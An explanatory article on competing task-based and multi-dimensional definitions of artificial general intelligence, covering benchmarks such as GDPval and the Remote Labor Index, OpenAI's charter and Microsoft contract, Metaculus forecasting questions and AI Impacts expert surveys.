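# Multi-dimensional and task-based definitions of artificial general intelligence

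## What a definition of AGI has to specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do about as wide a range of mental work as a person can, and do it about as well. By contrast, a narrow AI system such as a chess program may beat every human player but be useless for anything except chess. Companies, forecasters and cognitive scientists agree on little beyond this. They have proposed their own definitions, and a system can meet one while falling far short of another.

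Most of the proposed definitions are either task-based or multi-dimensional. Under a task-based definition, a system is AGI if it can do a stated set or share of human tasks or jobs. Under a multi-dimensional definition, it must reach a threshold on each of several separately measured dimensions, or on a combination of them. The dimensions are often mental abilities such as memory and reasoning, but they can also include speed or how long a system can keep working on one task.

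### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term combined both ideas. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, used "advanced artificial general intelligence" for systems that rival or surpass the human brain "in complexity and speed", that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that people could use in essentially any industrial or military operation where a human mind would otherwise be necessary. Complexity, speed and general knowledge could each be measured separately, while the rest of his wording is about jobs. Gubrud wrote the paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology, and his subject was arms races. He cared whether a machine could run a mine or a factory, fly an aeroplane or plan a battle, and said that it need not be conscious. He also pointed out that such machines would not tire, and that their owners could copy them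 without a 20-year education for each copy, so even this early account considered how much work the machines could do.

The term spread by another route. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalls that in about 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad, human-level abilities. He thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he asked friends for alternatives, and the AI researcher Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel said in a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that the phrase lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he had. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-authored, dates the suggestion to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper.

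The book's own definition, which Burnell and colleagues quote, required some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve new problems that the system "didn't know about at the time of their creation". It uses learning as a criterion instead of comparing the system with humans or mentioning jobs.

Later usage drifted towards work. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025), the term first meant a machine that could do any human task, making coffee and fixing cars included. As robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed this to tasks that a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of the "economically valuable" ones among them. (The article places the coinage in the mid-twentieth century, which is about forty years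 too early, so its account of the first stage deserves some caution.)

### The choices

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three unstated choices in an apparent definition like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions of access and effort. A fuller list has about half a dozen such choices.

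A definition of AGI must first specify whether it counts tasks, jobs or abilities. A task is a bounded piece of work, such as reconciling two ledgers. A job is a set of tasks carried out over months, and it includes deciding what to do next. Psychologists infer an ability, such as working memory, from tests built to isolate it. The definition must also specify breadth, which is how many kinds of ability or task a system covers, and depth, which is how well it performs within each kind, usually compared with people. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight notions of generality in use in machine learning. One is being able to perform many tasks fixed in advance, and another is being trainable for any task. The paper also objects that the choice of unit carries values. For example, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT,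 writes of outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", it treats unpaid work as less important, a judgment that no experiment could show to be right or wrong.

A definition of AGI also has to specify the reference population, the people against whom it measures "human level". Fortune (2026) describes one recent proposal that uses the well-educated adult; Burnell and colleagues prefer a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. This choice can matter more than any difference between systems. For example, a system can easily outdo the median adult at preparing a company's tax return, because the median adult cannot do it at all, but outdoing the median tax accountant is harder. If the standard is the best professional in every field, the system has to exceed every individual person, since nobody is the best at everything.

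A definition also has to set a threshold. "Most" tasks could mean 51% or 95%, and being able to do a task could mean succeeding half the time or nearly always. A definition with several scores also needs an aggregation rule, which combines them into one number or verdict. Rules differ in compensability, the degree to which a strength can make up for a weakness. A plain average is highly compensatory, while a rule that every score must clear a minimum is not compensatory at all.

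A definition of AGI should specify how much time and money a system may use, though both are easy to overlook. Science News reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's model o3 cost about $30 per puzzle on a reasoning test in its efficient mode and about $3,000 in another mode. A definition that omits cost treats the two modes alike, although the difference would matter to an employer. Throughput is the amount of successful work a system does per unit of time, given its speed, the number of copies running and the cost. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of cognitive faculties because it depends partly on hardware and networks. They still want evaluators to measure it everywhere, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is worth more than one that takes six hours.

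A definition of AGI has to specify the system's equipment as part of the test conditions. An AI model usually runs within a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues recommend evaluating the model and its built-in tools together, since people will use them together. They concede that this makes a model "more intelligent" whenever someone improves its harness, which is awkward because we wouldn't say a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator.

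Finally, a definition has to specify whether AGI must be able to do physical work. Gubrud's definition includes running a mine and piloting an aeroplane, while a definition limited to "tasks at a computer" excludes them. Excluding physical work makes AGI much easier to reach. It also changes what reaching AGI would imply for the economy, since much work is done away from a desk.

"Coherence" has two senses in discussions of AGI. It can mean coherence over time, which is the capacity to pursue one goal through a long task without losing track of it, or balance across abilities, which is the absence of very weak abilities among strong ones. A system's scores on each ability, reported separately, make up its cognitive profile, and a profile with both very high and very low scores is called jagged. A system with a perfectly even profile could still lose track of its goal after an hour.

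### Two invented systems

Suppose an office lists 100 tasks, each with the standard and time limit that a competent employee would meet. System A works quickly and well and completes 85 of them, but it retains nothing between sessions. System B performs like the median adult on each of ten mental abilities, but at about a fifth of human speed. It finishes only 30 of the tasks within the time limits, but would finish 82 without them because it can learn the tasks it does not know.

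On a scale where the median adult scores 100 on each of the ten abilities, B scores 100 on all ten, and A scores 130 on nine and 0 on long-term memory.

| Rule for calling a system AGI | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80 of the 100 tasks, within human time | Yes (85) | No (30) |
| At least 80 of the 100 tasks, no time limit | Yes (85) | Yes (82) |
| At least 100 on every ability | No (lowest score 0) | Yes (lowest score 100) |
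| An average of at least 100 across abilities | Yes (117) | Yes (100) |
| At least 100 on every ability, and human speed | No | No |

A does better on the task list, whether or not time counts, but B is well ahead under the rule that every ability must reach the human median. Task-based and multi-dimensional definitions disagree in the same way, and further testing would not settle the disagreement because both sides already accept all the results.

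Choices within each family also affect how A scores. Averaging the abilities puts A ahead again, because its nine strong scores outweigh the missing one. If the office counts jobs instead of tasks, A's 85 may mean very little, because an employee who needs a new briefing every morning on every client and unfinished file can hardly hold a job, however good each day's work is. Someone could also add a notebook file to A's harness for A to read at the start of each session. Whether this raises A's memory score depends on whether the notebook counts as part of A.

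Whether a real claim holds also depends on the definition. Aguilera Briones used sources from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It did not hold under definitions based on levels of capability, human intelligence testing or learning efficiency, and it could not be judged under economic definitions without evidence that the systems were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, with no independent check, so the details are open to argument, but the overall disagreement between definitions is hard to dismiss.

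### Intelligence without a list of human tasks

Some researchers have tried to avoid most of these choices by defining intelligence itself, with no list of jobs and no comparison with people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled dozens of existing definitions down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into mathematics. An agent here is anything that takes actions and receives observations and rewards. An environment is whatever sends those back: a game, a puzzle, a market. The measure is

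Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

The formula covers every environment that a computer could simulate. For each one, V is the total reward that the agent π can expect to collect, on a scale where the maximum possible is 1. The formula multiplies each V by a weight that halves with every extra bit in K, the length of the shortest program describing the environment, and adds up the results. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

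The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. The expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58. The score depends mostly on breadth. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets nearly full marks in one fairly complex environment and almost nothing elsewhere, so a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher.

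The measure has obvious gaps as a definition of AGI. It sets no threshold, and Legg and Hutter do not know where a human would rank, though they think people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Nobody can calculate the measure exactly because K is not computable, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to weight them. This is a serious objection because an infinite sum needs some weighting, and if simplicity does not fix the weights, somebody has to choose them, as with the tasks on an office list.

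On throughput, Legg and Hutter write that adding limits on resources to the definition of intelligence is "either superfluous, or wrong". If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. They still care about efficiency as an engineering goal, and their measure does reward an agent for learning quickly from little data.

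*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence entirely by that last kind of efficiency, or skill-acquisition efficiency. This is how well a system turns its priors (what it started with) and its experience (its practice) into skill across a range of tasks, with more credit where the new situations differ more from anything it has met. Chollet argues that skill alone is not enough to show intelligence, because developers can give a system skill at any task with enough built-in knowledge or training data. We can infer intelligence from a person's skill at chess because no one is born knowing the game and the player had to learn it with a general-purpose mind. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill some other way. If two systems reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after fifty hands and the other after fifty million, the first is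 more intelligent by this definition, even if the second took less time.

To test this, he built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that require only knowledge close to what humans have innately. In a typical puzzle, the solver sees a few examples of patterns in coloured grids and has to produce the next grid. Not everyone accepts that this approach captures generality. The computer scientist Ben Recht told Science News that ARC is "so specific and weird". *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, raises doubts about whether the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence.

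Chollet himself writes that performance on a task is the right thing to measure if and only if handling that task as specified is all one wants from the system. An office deciding whether to hand over its payroll may well want nothing more. But task performance is a poor guide to how the same system would handle work that nobody thought to include in the tests.

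## Definitions by economically valuable work

The best-known task-based definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In the charter, OpenAI also promises to stop competing and start helping if a rival project with good values and a proper concern for safety comes close to building AGI first. This would typically apply once the rival has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, so applying the promise requires knowing what would count as success.

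The idea of judging machines by paid work is older than OpenAI's definition. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test", under which machines reach human level when they can do the jobs that people do for pay. His lecture slides presented it alongside the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They also listed sample jobs, including convention planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist and computer programmer. A system confined to a computer could not do the cleaner's job. OpenAI's definition doesn't exempt physical work either, though most attempts to measure progress towards it leave such work out.

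### The charter's wording

Whether a system can do "most" economically valuable work depends on whether work is measured by tasks, hours or wages. Suppose a clinic's work consists of ten tasks, and a system can do the seven that involve paperwork. Those seven take up 45% of the staff's hours but account for only 30% of the wages, because receptionists do much of the paperwork and doctors do most of the rest.

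The same thing happens with real figures. According to Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in the US economy, but these tasks make up only 34% of working hours. Adding the tasks open to language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, raises the share of working time that Anthropic calls "exposed" to about 80%. Only a loose reading of these figures supports the claim that machines can already do most work, because the robots mostly manage their tasks in limited settings, and exposure is a much weaker standard than outperforming the people who do the job now.

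The phrase "most economically valuable work" is also grammatically ambiguous. It normally means the majority of all work that has economic value, but it could mean the work that is most valuable. A system that replaced only surgeons and investment bankers might qualify under the second reading but would fall far short under the first.

"Outperform" leaves open which people the system is compared with, and whether on quality, speed or price. Taken strictly, it also means that a system that exactly matched professionals at everything would not be AGI.

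"Highly autonomous" adds a requirement that a pure task test lacks. In such a test, other people choose the task, write the instructions, collect the files and check the result, whereas an employee does much of this alone. The charter sets no limit on how much supervision a "highly autonomous" system can have. This omission matters because supervision can use up nearly all the time that a fast system saves.

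Because the charter refers to "systems" in the plural, a literal reading would also count a large enough collection of narrow machines as AGI. Driving software, a bookkeeping program and a warehouse robot might together cover a lot of paid work, although none of them is general. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* avoids this problem by defining AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That definition is based on ability and doesn't mention work, so it belongs to a different family from the charter's.

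### GDPval

OpenAI also produced the closest thing to a direct test of the charter's definition, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it includes the occupations with the largest total wages among those whose tasks are at least 60% digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. Professionals from these occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. An account manager might have to prepare a quotation in a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

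Other experts from the same occupation graded the work blind. They received the request and its files, and ranked unlabelled pieces of work by a person and one or more models. A comparison took over an hour. The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, so a single verdict is fairly noisy. The blinding was also imperfect, because Grok's output sometimes contained its name. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round on the 220 tasks that OpenAI has made public. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons.

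Scores then rose quickly. In February 2026 the top result was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro, and OpenAI has since reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. These figures include ties. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) splits the 74% into 60% wins and 14% ties. A slightly different version of the same model scored 71% including ties but won outright only half the time, so whether it "outperformed" professionals at most of these tasks depends on how ties are counted.

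Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out what supervision costs. On the public tasks, a professional needed 404 minutes on average, and an expert needed 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 produced an attempt about 90 times faster than the professional. Now suppose that an expert reviews every attempt and does the task from scratch whenever the attempt falls short. The expected time is

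model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time.

With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, that comes to roughly 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which reduces the ninety-fold speed-up to a factor of 1.12. With the older GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, the procedure takes longer than having the professional do the task without the model. The calculation also leaves out the damage from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses. Other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 3% of its attempts catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong in real use. Their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar".

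In a second experiment that also bears on autonomy, the researchers cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where in the files to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The headline scores therefore reflect performance with unusually good instructions.

### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, took their tasks from an actual market. The researchers, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work. After filtering these samples and adding some projects from other sources, they had 240 projects. Each includes the brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The projects include animated advertisements, architectural plans,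 product designs and music arrangements. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $632.60, while the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

Three human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as satisfying the brief at least as well. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In the first round, it was 2.5% for the best system, an AI agent called Manus, and 1.7% for GPT-5. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the deliverables, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted or unusable files in 17.6%. One typical failure was an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

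The results also differ depending on whether "most" is measured by the number of projects or by their dollar value. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the value. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each completed 2.1% of the projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858.

The latest scores are higher but still low. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 reaches 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reaches 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reaches 6.3%. (The Decoder reported 16.1% for Fable 5, which the Center has since revised.) Part of the rise may come from the harness, which gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client would. In the original runs, according to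 Brand and Burnham, models had one hour and little of the relevant software. But better equipment cannot explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% after an earlier round of improvements.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model has no score on Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard, and the benchmark tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* don't include a GDPval result for it.

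### Why the two scores differ so much

GPT-5.5 matches or beats professionals on 84.9% of GDPval tasks but completes 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. The scores differ because the two tests sample different work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*, written about the first round of scores, attributed the discrepancy to the content and context of the tasks, and content probably explains most of it. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing that produces a document or spreadsheet. For the Remote Labor Index, Mazeika and colleagues needed projects that evaluators could judge by looking or listening, which tilted their sample towards design, video and three-dimensional modelling, where current models are weak. Even in the first round, the few projects that AI agents completed tended to involve audio, images, report writing or code for charts.

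The standard for success also differs. A client who commissions a 3D model with five matching animations will reject the package if one animation is broken. In GDPval, a typical task produces a single file, and the expert only has to say which version is better.

The evidence is mixed on whether length explains the difference. The freelance projects take people about four times as long, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that models won less often on longer tasks. But when the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by the time a professional had needed, success did not fall with length. Models still failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, and finished some long ones in minutes.

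Neither test comes close to sampling "most economically valuable work". Both exclude physical labour and anything that requires talking to other people, such as tutoring or managing a team, and both supply all the necessary information at the start. Brand and Burnham, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, expect AI systems that do better on these tests to be more useful in practice. But they argue that even a perfect score would show that workers could delegate more of the execution and would spend more of their own time planning and checking the results, not that AI could take over a whole profession.

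### From tasks to jobs

A score for tasks can't be converted directly into a score for jobs, because a person must still do any part of a job that the system can't. If 100 jobs have 20 different tasks each, a system that can do 1,800 of the 2,000 tasks automates 90% of them. The number of jobs it automates depends on how the other 200 tasks are distributed among the jobs.

If 100 jobs each consist of 20 tasks and a system can do 90% of all the tasks, the number of jobs it can do completely depends on how the 200 tasks it cannot do are distributed. If they are all in the same ten jobs, the system can do the other 90. If they are distributed at random, each job has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of containing none of them, so the system can do about 12 jobs. If every job contains two of them, the system can do none.

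The last case is probably closest to office work, where many jobs share the same few obstacles, such as calming an angry client or finding out what a manager really wants. Even if failures were random, the system would need to do nearly 97% of tasks to do half of the jobs. Surveys of AI researchers ask about tasks and occupations separately, and a respondent could understandably give very different dates for the two.

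The workers could still lose their jobs. If all the tasks take equal time and the employer can separate them, the 200 remaining tasks amount to full-time work for ten people. The firm could then redesign its jobs and employ ten people instead of 100, even though the system could not have taken over any of the original jobs. Counting whole jobs understates the effect on employment here, and counting tasks overstates what the system can do without help. The phrase "highly autonomous" suggests counting jobs, but "work" could mean either jobs or tasks.

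### AGI in the contract with Microsoft

For several years, the meaning of AGI also mattered commercially, because under earlier versions of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a major shareholder, Microsoft's rights depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The definition in OpenAI's charter would have been very difficult to enforce in a dispute. According to press reports in December 2024, based on documents obtained by The Information, the companies had agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. The figure comes from those reports, not from a public statement by either company.

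Such a threshold is easier to audit than "most economically valuable work", but it measures earnings rather than what a system can do. A company could earn $100 billion from one narrow product with no serious competitors, or build a system that fully met the charter's definition and earn little from it because three rivals sold the same thing at cost.

iClarified (2026) describes an independent panel that would have decided when OpenAI had reached AGI. Directions on Microsoft (2026) dates the previous amendment to the companies' agreement to late 2025. On 27 February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been reached had not changed.

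Two months later, in matching statements of April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI announced that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The term on revenue does not mention AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft both took it to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied. This seems right, at least for the payments, since declaring AGI would not end payments that continue regardless of technological progress. The companies had first relied on a definition of AGI, then added a body to apply it, and now used fixed dates instead.

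In the same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published new principles for the company. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), they focus less on a future AGI and more on the present than the 2018 charter did. They still refer to working with "other AGI efforts".

### Value, ability and the market

A more general objection, suggested by the contract's history, is that economic value depends on markets as well as on what a system can do. According to Anthropic's figures, robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks, though only in limited settings, but they are cheaper than human labour for just 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling as they have in the past, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. A rise in wages or a fall in the price of motors would raise this share without making any robot more capable. Regulation and customers' preferences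 also affect what firms adopt. Patwardhan and colleagues treat adoption as a lagging indicator because electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy.

This counts heavily against a profit threshold. It counts less against the charter, which uses the verb "outperform", because a system can outperform people at work that nobody has yet hired it to do. Patwardhan and colleagues follow this reading in GDPval, measuring the quality of the work directly so that people can judge its economic relevance before firms adopt the technology. But the market still influences the choice of tasks, since wages determined which occupations they included, so the objection that this treats unpaid care as less important applies here too.

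Defenders of the definition can reply that many of its users want to know about economic value. A finance ministry planning for unemployment, or a forecaster estimating growth, has little use for a system's score on a memory test if employers won't pay for what the system can do, so the definition's dependence on price is useful to them. This is a good reply for those purposes, but it supports reporting ability and cost separately. Anthropic's two robot figures are informative because they appear side by side, and a single verdict of "AGI" or "not AGI" would hide the gap between them.

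The charter also doesn't specify which year's work counts. When machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall, and people move to work that machines can't do. If "most economically valuable work" always means the work that is valuable today, tasks drop out of the total as machines take them over, and AI could keep falling short of the definition even while machines did nearly everything that people did for pay in 2018. Statisticians handle a similar problem in measuring inflation by pricing a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues likewise keep their 240 projects constant and calculate how far the total cost falls when AI does the projects that it can do acceptably for less.

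A fixed basket has the opposite weakness, because a system could do everything in it and still be unable to learn anything new. The electronic calculator put human calculators out of work, but it could not learn the jobs they took next. Mazeika and colleagues think AI will be different, because a system that automated all current remote work, without merely overfitting to the test, would probably have many of the general cognitive skills that people use to learn new jobs. This prediction is plausible, but performance on today's work cannot confirm that a system has those skills.

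## Definitions used in forecasting questions and expert surveys

A forecast of AGI needs a definition that somebody can apply later. Two people betting on whether AGI will arrive by 2030 must agree beforehand on what would settle the bet, and they would argue over the phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. The organiser of *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, promised to settle the question by whether "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had been reached. One trader wanted to bet but refused these terms, saying that industry experts are biased, and told the organiser to define the milestone instead.

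Settling a question in this way is called resolving it, and the easiest definitions to resolve are lists of tasks with pass marks. Anyone can check whether a system scored 90% on a published set of questions, but people could argue for years about whether it has human-level judgment. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, that verifiable criteria are necessarily narrower than most ideas of AGI. They expect forecasting sites to give earlier dates than surveys that use broader definitions, because narrower targets are easier to hit.

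### The two Metaculus questions

The website Metaculus combines its users' forecasts into a single community prediction. Its two main AGI questions are about the first "weakly general" AI system and the first "general" one, and each has attracted more than 1,800 forecasters. Anthony (2020) posted the weaker question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*. An early version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, explains that AGI is hard to define precisely and that the author wanted a definition tied to established benchmarks, even if this set a somewhat lower bar. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* records the criteria for the general question as of March 2026. The dates in the table are those Metaculus showed in late October 2026.

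| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, and judges trying to expose the machine |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on Winograd schemas | 90% on average across exam questions in many subjects |
| Mathematics or programming | 75th percentile on the maths section of the SAT | 90% on interview-level programming problems, with one answer per problem |
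| Game or physical task | Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions |
| Median date | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| Middle half of the forecast | September 2026 to November 2029 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The Loebner Prize is a defunct chatbot contest. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that can be resolved only with knowledge of the world. In "the parcel would not go through the letterbox because it was too wide", the reader must infer that "it" is the parcel. The SAT is an American university entrance exam, which the system must read from images of the pages. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the system must explore all 24 rooms using only the picture on the screen and the ordinary controls.

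Both questions require a single unified system that can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem or describe what it sees while playing the game. This excludes a bundle of four specialised programs, which a literal reading of OpenAI's charter would allow. The tests for weakly general AI are supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while those for general AI need only be possible for at least some people. The Ferrari task also makes the general AI question partly a forecast about robotics, because a system that could do every office job but could not control a robot would fail it.

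Questions that use a list of tests can still depend on human judgment. The weaker question can resolve through a direct demonstration or a credible statement by the developer. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

### How one test can hold a question open

By February 2026, the weaker question was arguably close to resolving. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported a tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing a weak version of the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas, and GPT-4 with the SAT, leaving only the Atari game unmet.

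The tally is generous because it combines three models and the question requires one. A newer model could probably match all three results, but the Turing test is also open to dispute. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that it was the hardest of the four tests because it was the only adversarial one. A system that fools casual judges in a short chat might not fool judges who are determined to catch it.

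Still, the Atari game is the clearest obstacle, for reasons that may have little to do with ability. A company that sells an AI model to offices and programmers gains almost nothing from having it learn a 1984 video game under these exact conditions and publishing the result. Forecasters therefore have to estimate whether anyone will try. One trader on the Manifold market for 2025 bet against weak AGI because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

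The history of the forecasts fits this explanation. The Metaculus median was October 2025 when that Manifold market opened. It had moved to April 2027 by the end of August 2025 and to October 2027 two months later, even though models had kept improving. Over the following year it moved only about six weeks earlier, to September 2027, while the median for general AI moved about two and a half years earlier, from June 2033 to November 2030. If forecasters were considering only the systems' capabilities, the two medians would probably have moved by more similar amounts.

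In the October 2026 forecast for weakly general AI, a quarter of the probability fell before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. This may not be a mistake, because the question resolves to the date when the system and its capabilities were first described in public, even if the judges accept it only later. Some forecasters may therefore believe that a qualifying system already exists but nobody has demonstrated it. Others may not have updated their forecasts.

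The game is still a useful test, though, because it is the only item on the weaker list that requires a system to learn something within a fixed amount of practice, which is close to what Chollet means by intelligence. A model can do well on the other three using skill it picked up in training. Even in the game, a model that has read guides to it starts with an advantage over a true beginner. Dropping the game would make the question easier to resolve but would remove the requirement most relevant to generality.

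Passing every test might not be enough either. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system could meet the criteria for general AI without being able to develop truly novel capabilities for itself. The market gave a 76% chance that the question would prove too weak. Only seven people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence, but the concern is reasonable because developers can prepare for a fixed list of tests.

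### Every task or every occupation

Surveys can use broader definitions than forecasting questions because nobody has to judge whether the defined event has happened. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has conducted the longest-running survey of AI researchers since 2016. It asks some respondents about "high-level machine intelligence" and others about "full automation of labor". It defines high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, unaided, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

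These sound like nearly the same event. If anything, full automation of occupations should come first or at the same time, because machines that can do every task can do all the tasks in any occupation, and "every task" might also include some that nobody does for a living. A system that can do 90% of tasks may not be able to do 90% of jobs, but that gap should disappear at 100%.

The answers go the other way, by a very wide margin. The table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The dates for high-level machine intelligence and both dates for the latest round come from an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The earlier dates for full automation come from Manifold's *Will the next Expert Survey on Progress in AI estimate 50% chance*.

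| Survey round | Respondents | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Sarma and colleagues give 2060 rather than 2059 for the 2022 round. AI Impacts wrote that the two questions "got very different answers" in 2023, as they always had. Respondents that year gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037. The two groups' forecasts were therefore a decade apart at the 10% level, compared with nearly seven decades at the 50% level.

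The last row comes from AI Impacts' survey *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Its data were already about 21 months old, which is a long time in this field. According to Portfolio, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because these companies now publish less at such venues. These problems are good reasons to distrust the exact dates, but they don't explain the gap between the answers to the two questions, since they affect both.

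The organisers say they don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in the definitions and in how the questions were asked may contribute. They have previously suggested several possible reasons. Respondents asked about full automation had to consider particular occupations first, and thinking through real jobs may have made the difficulties more vivid. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task".

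Another possible explanation for the gap is that respondents thought about adoption. Sarma and colleagues take this view when they write that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the definition refers to machines that "could be built", and the survey instructions were to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore respects in which being human is an advantage in itself, as for a jury member. Adoption could therefore explain the gap only if respondents misread the question.

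The effect of thinking through real jobs is perhaps the most natural explanation, but no experiment has isolated it.

The statistical analysis adds some uncertainty too. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and that both steps involve judgment. A date like 2116, almost a century after the survey, probably depends heavily on those choices. The order of the two dates is more reliable than the exact gap between them, since it has been the same in all four rounds.

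### A higher bar and a looser one

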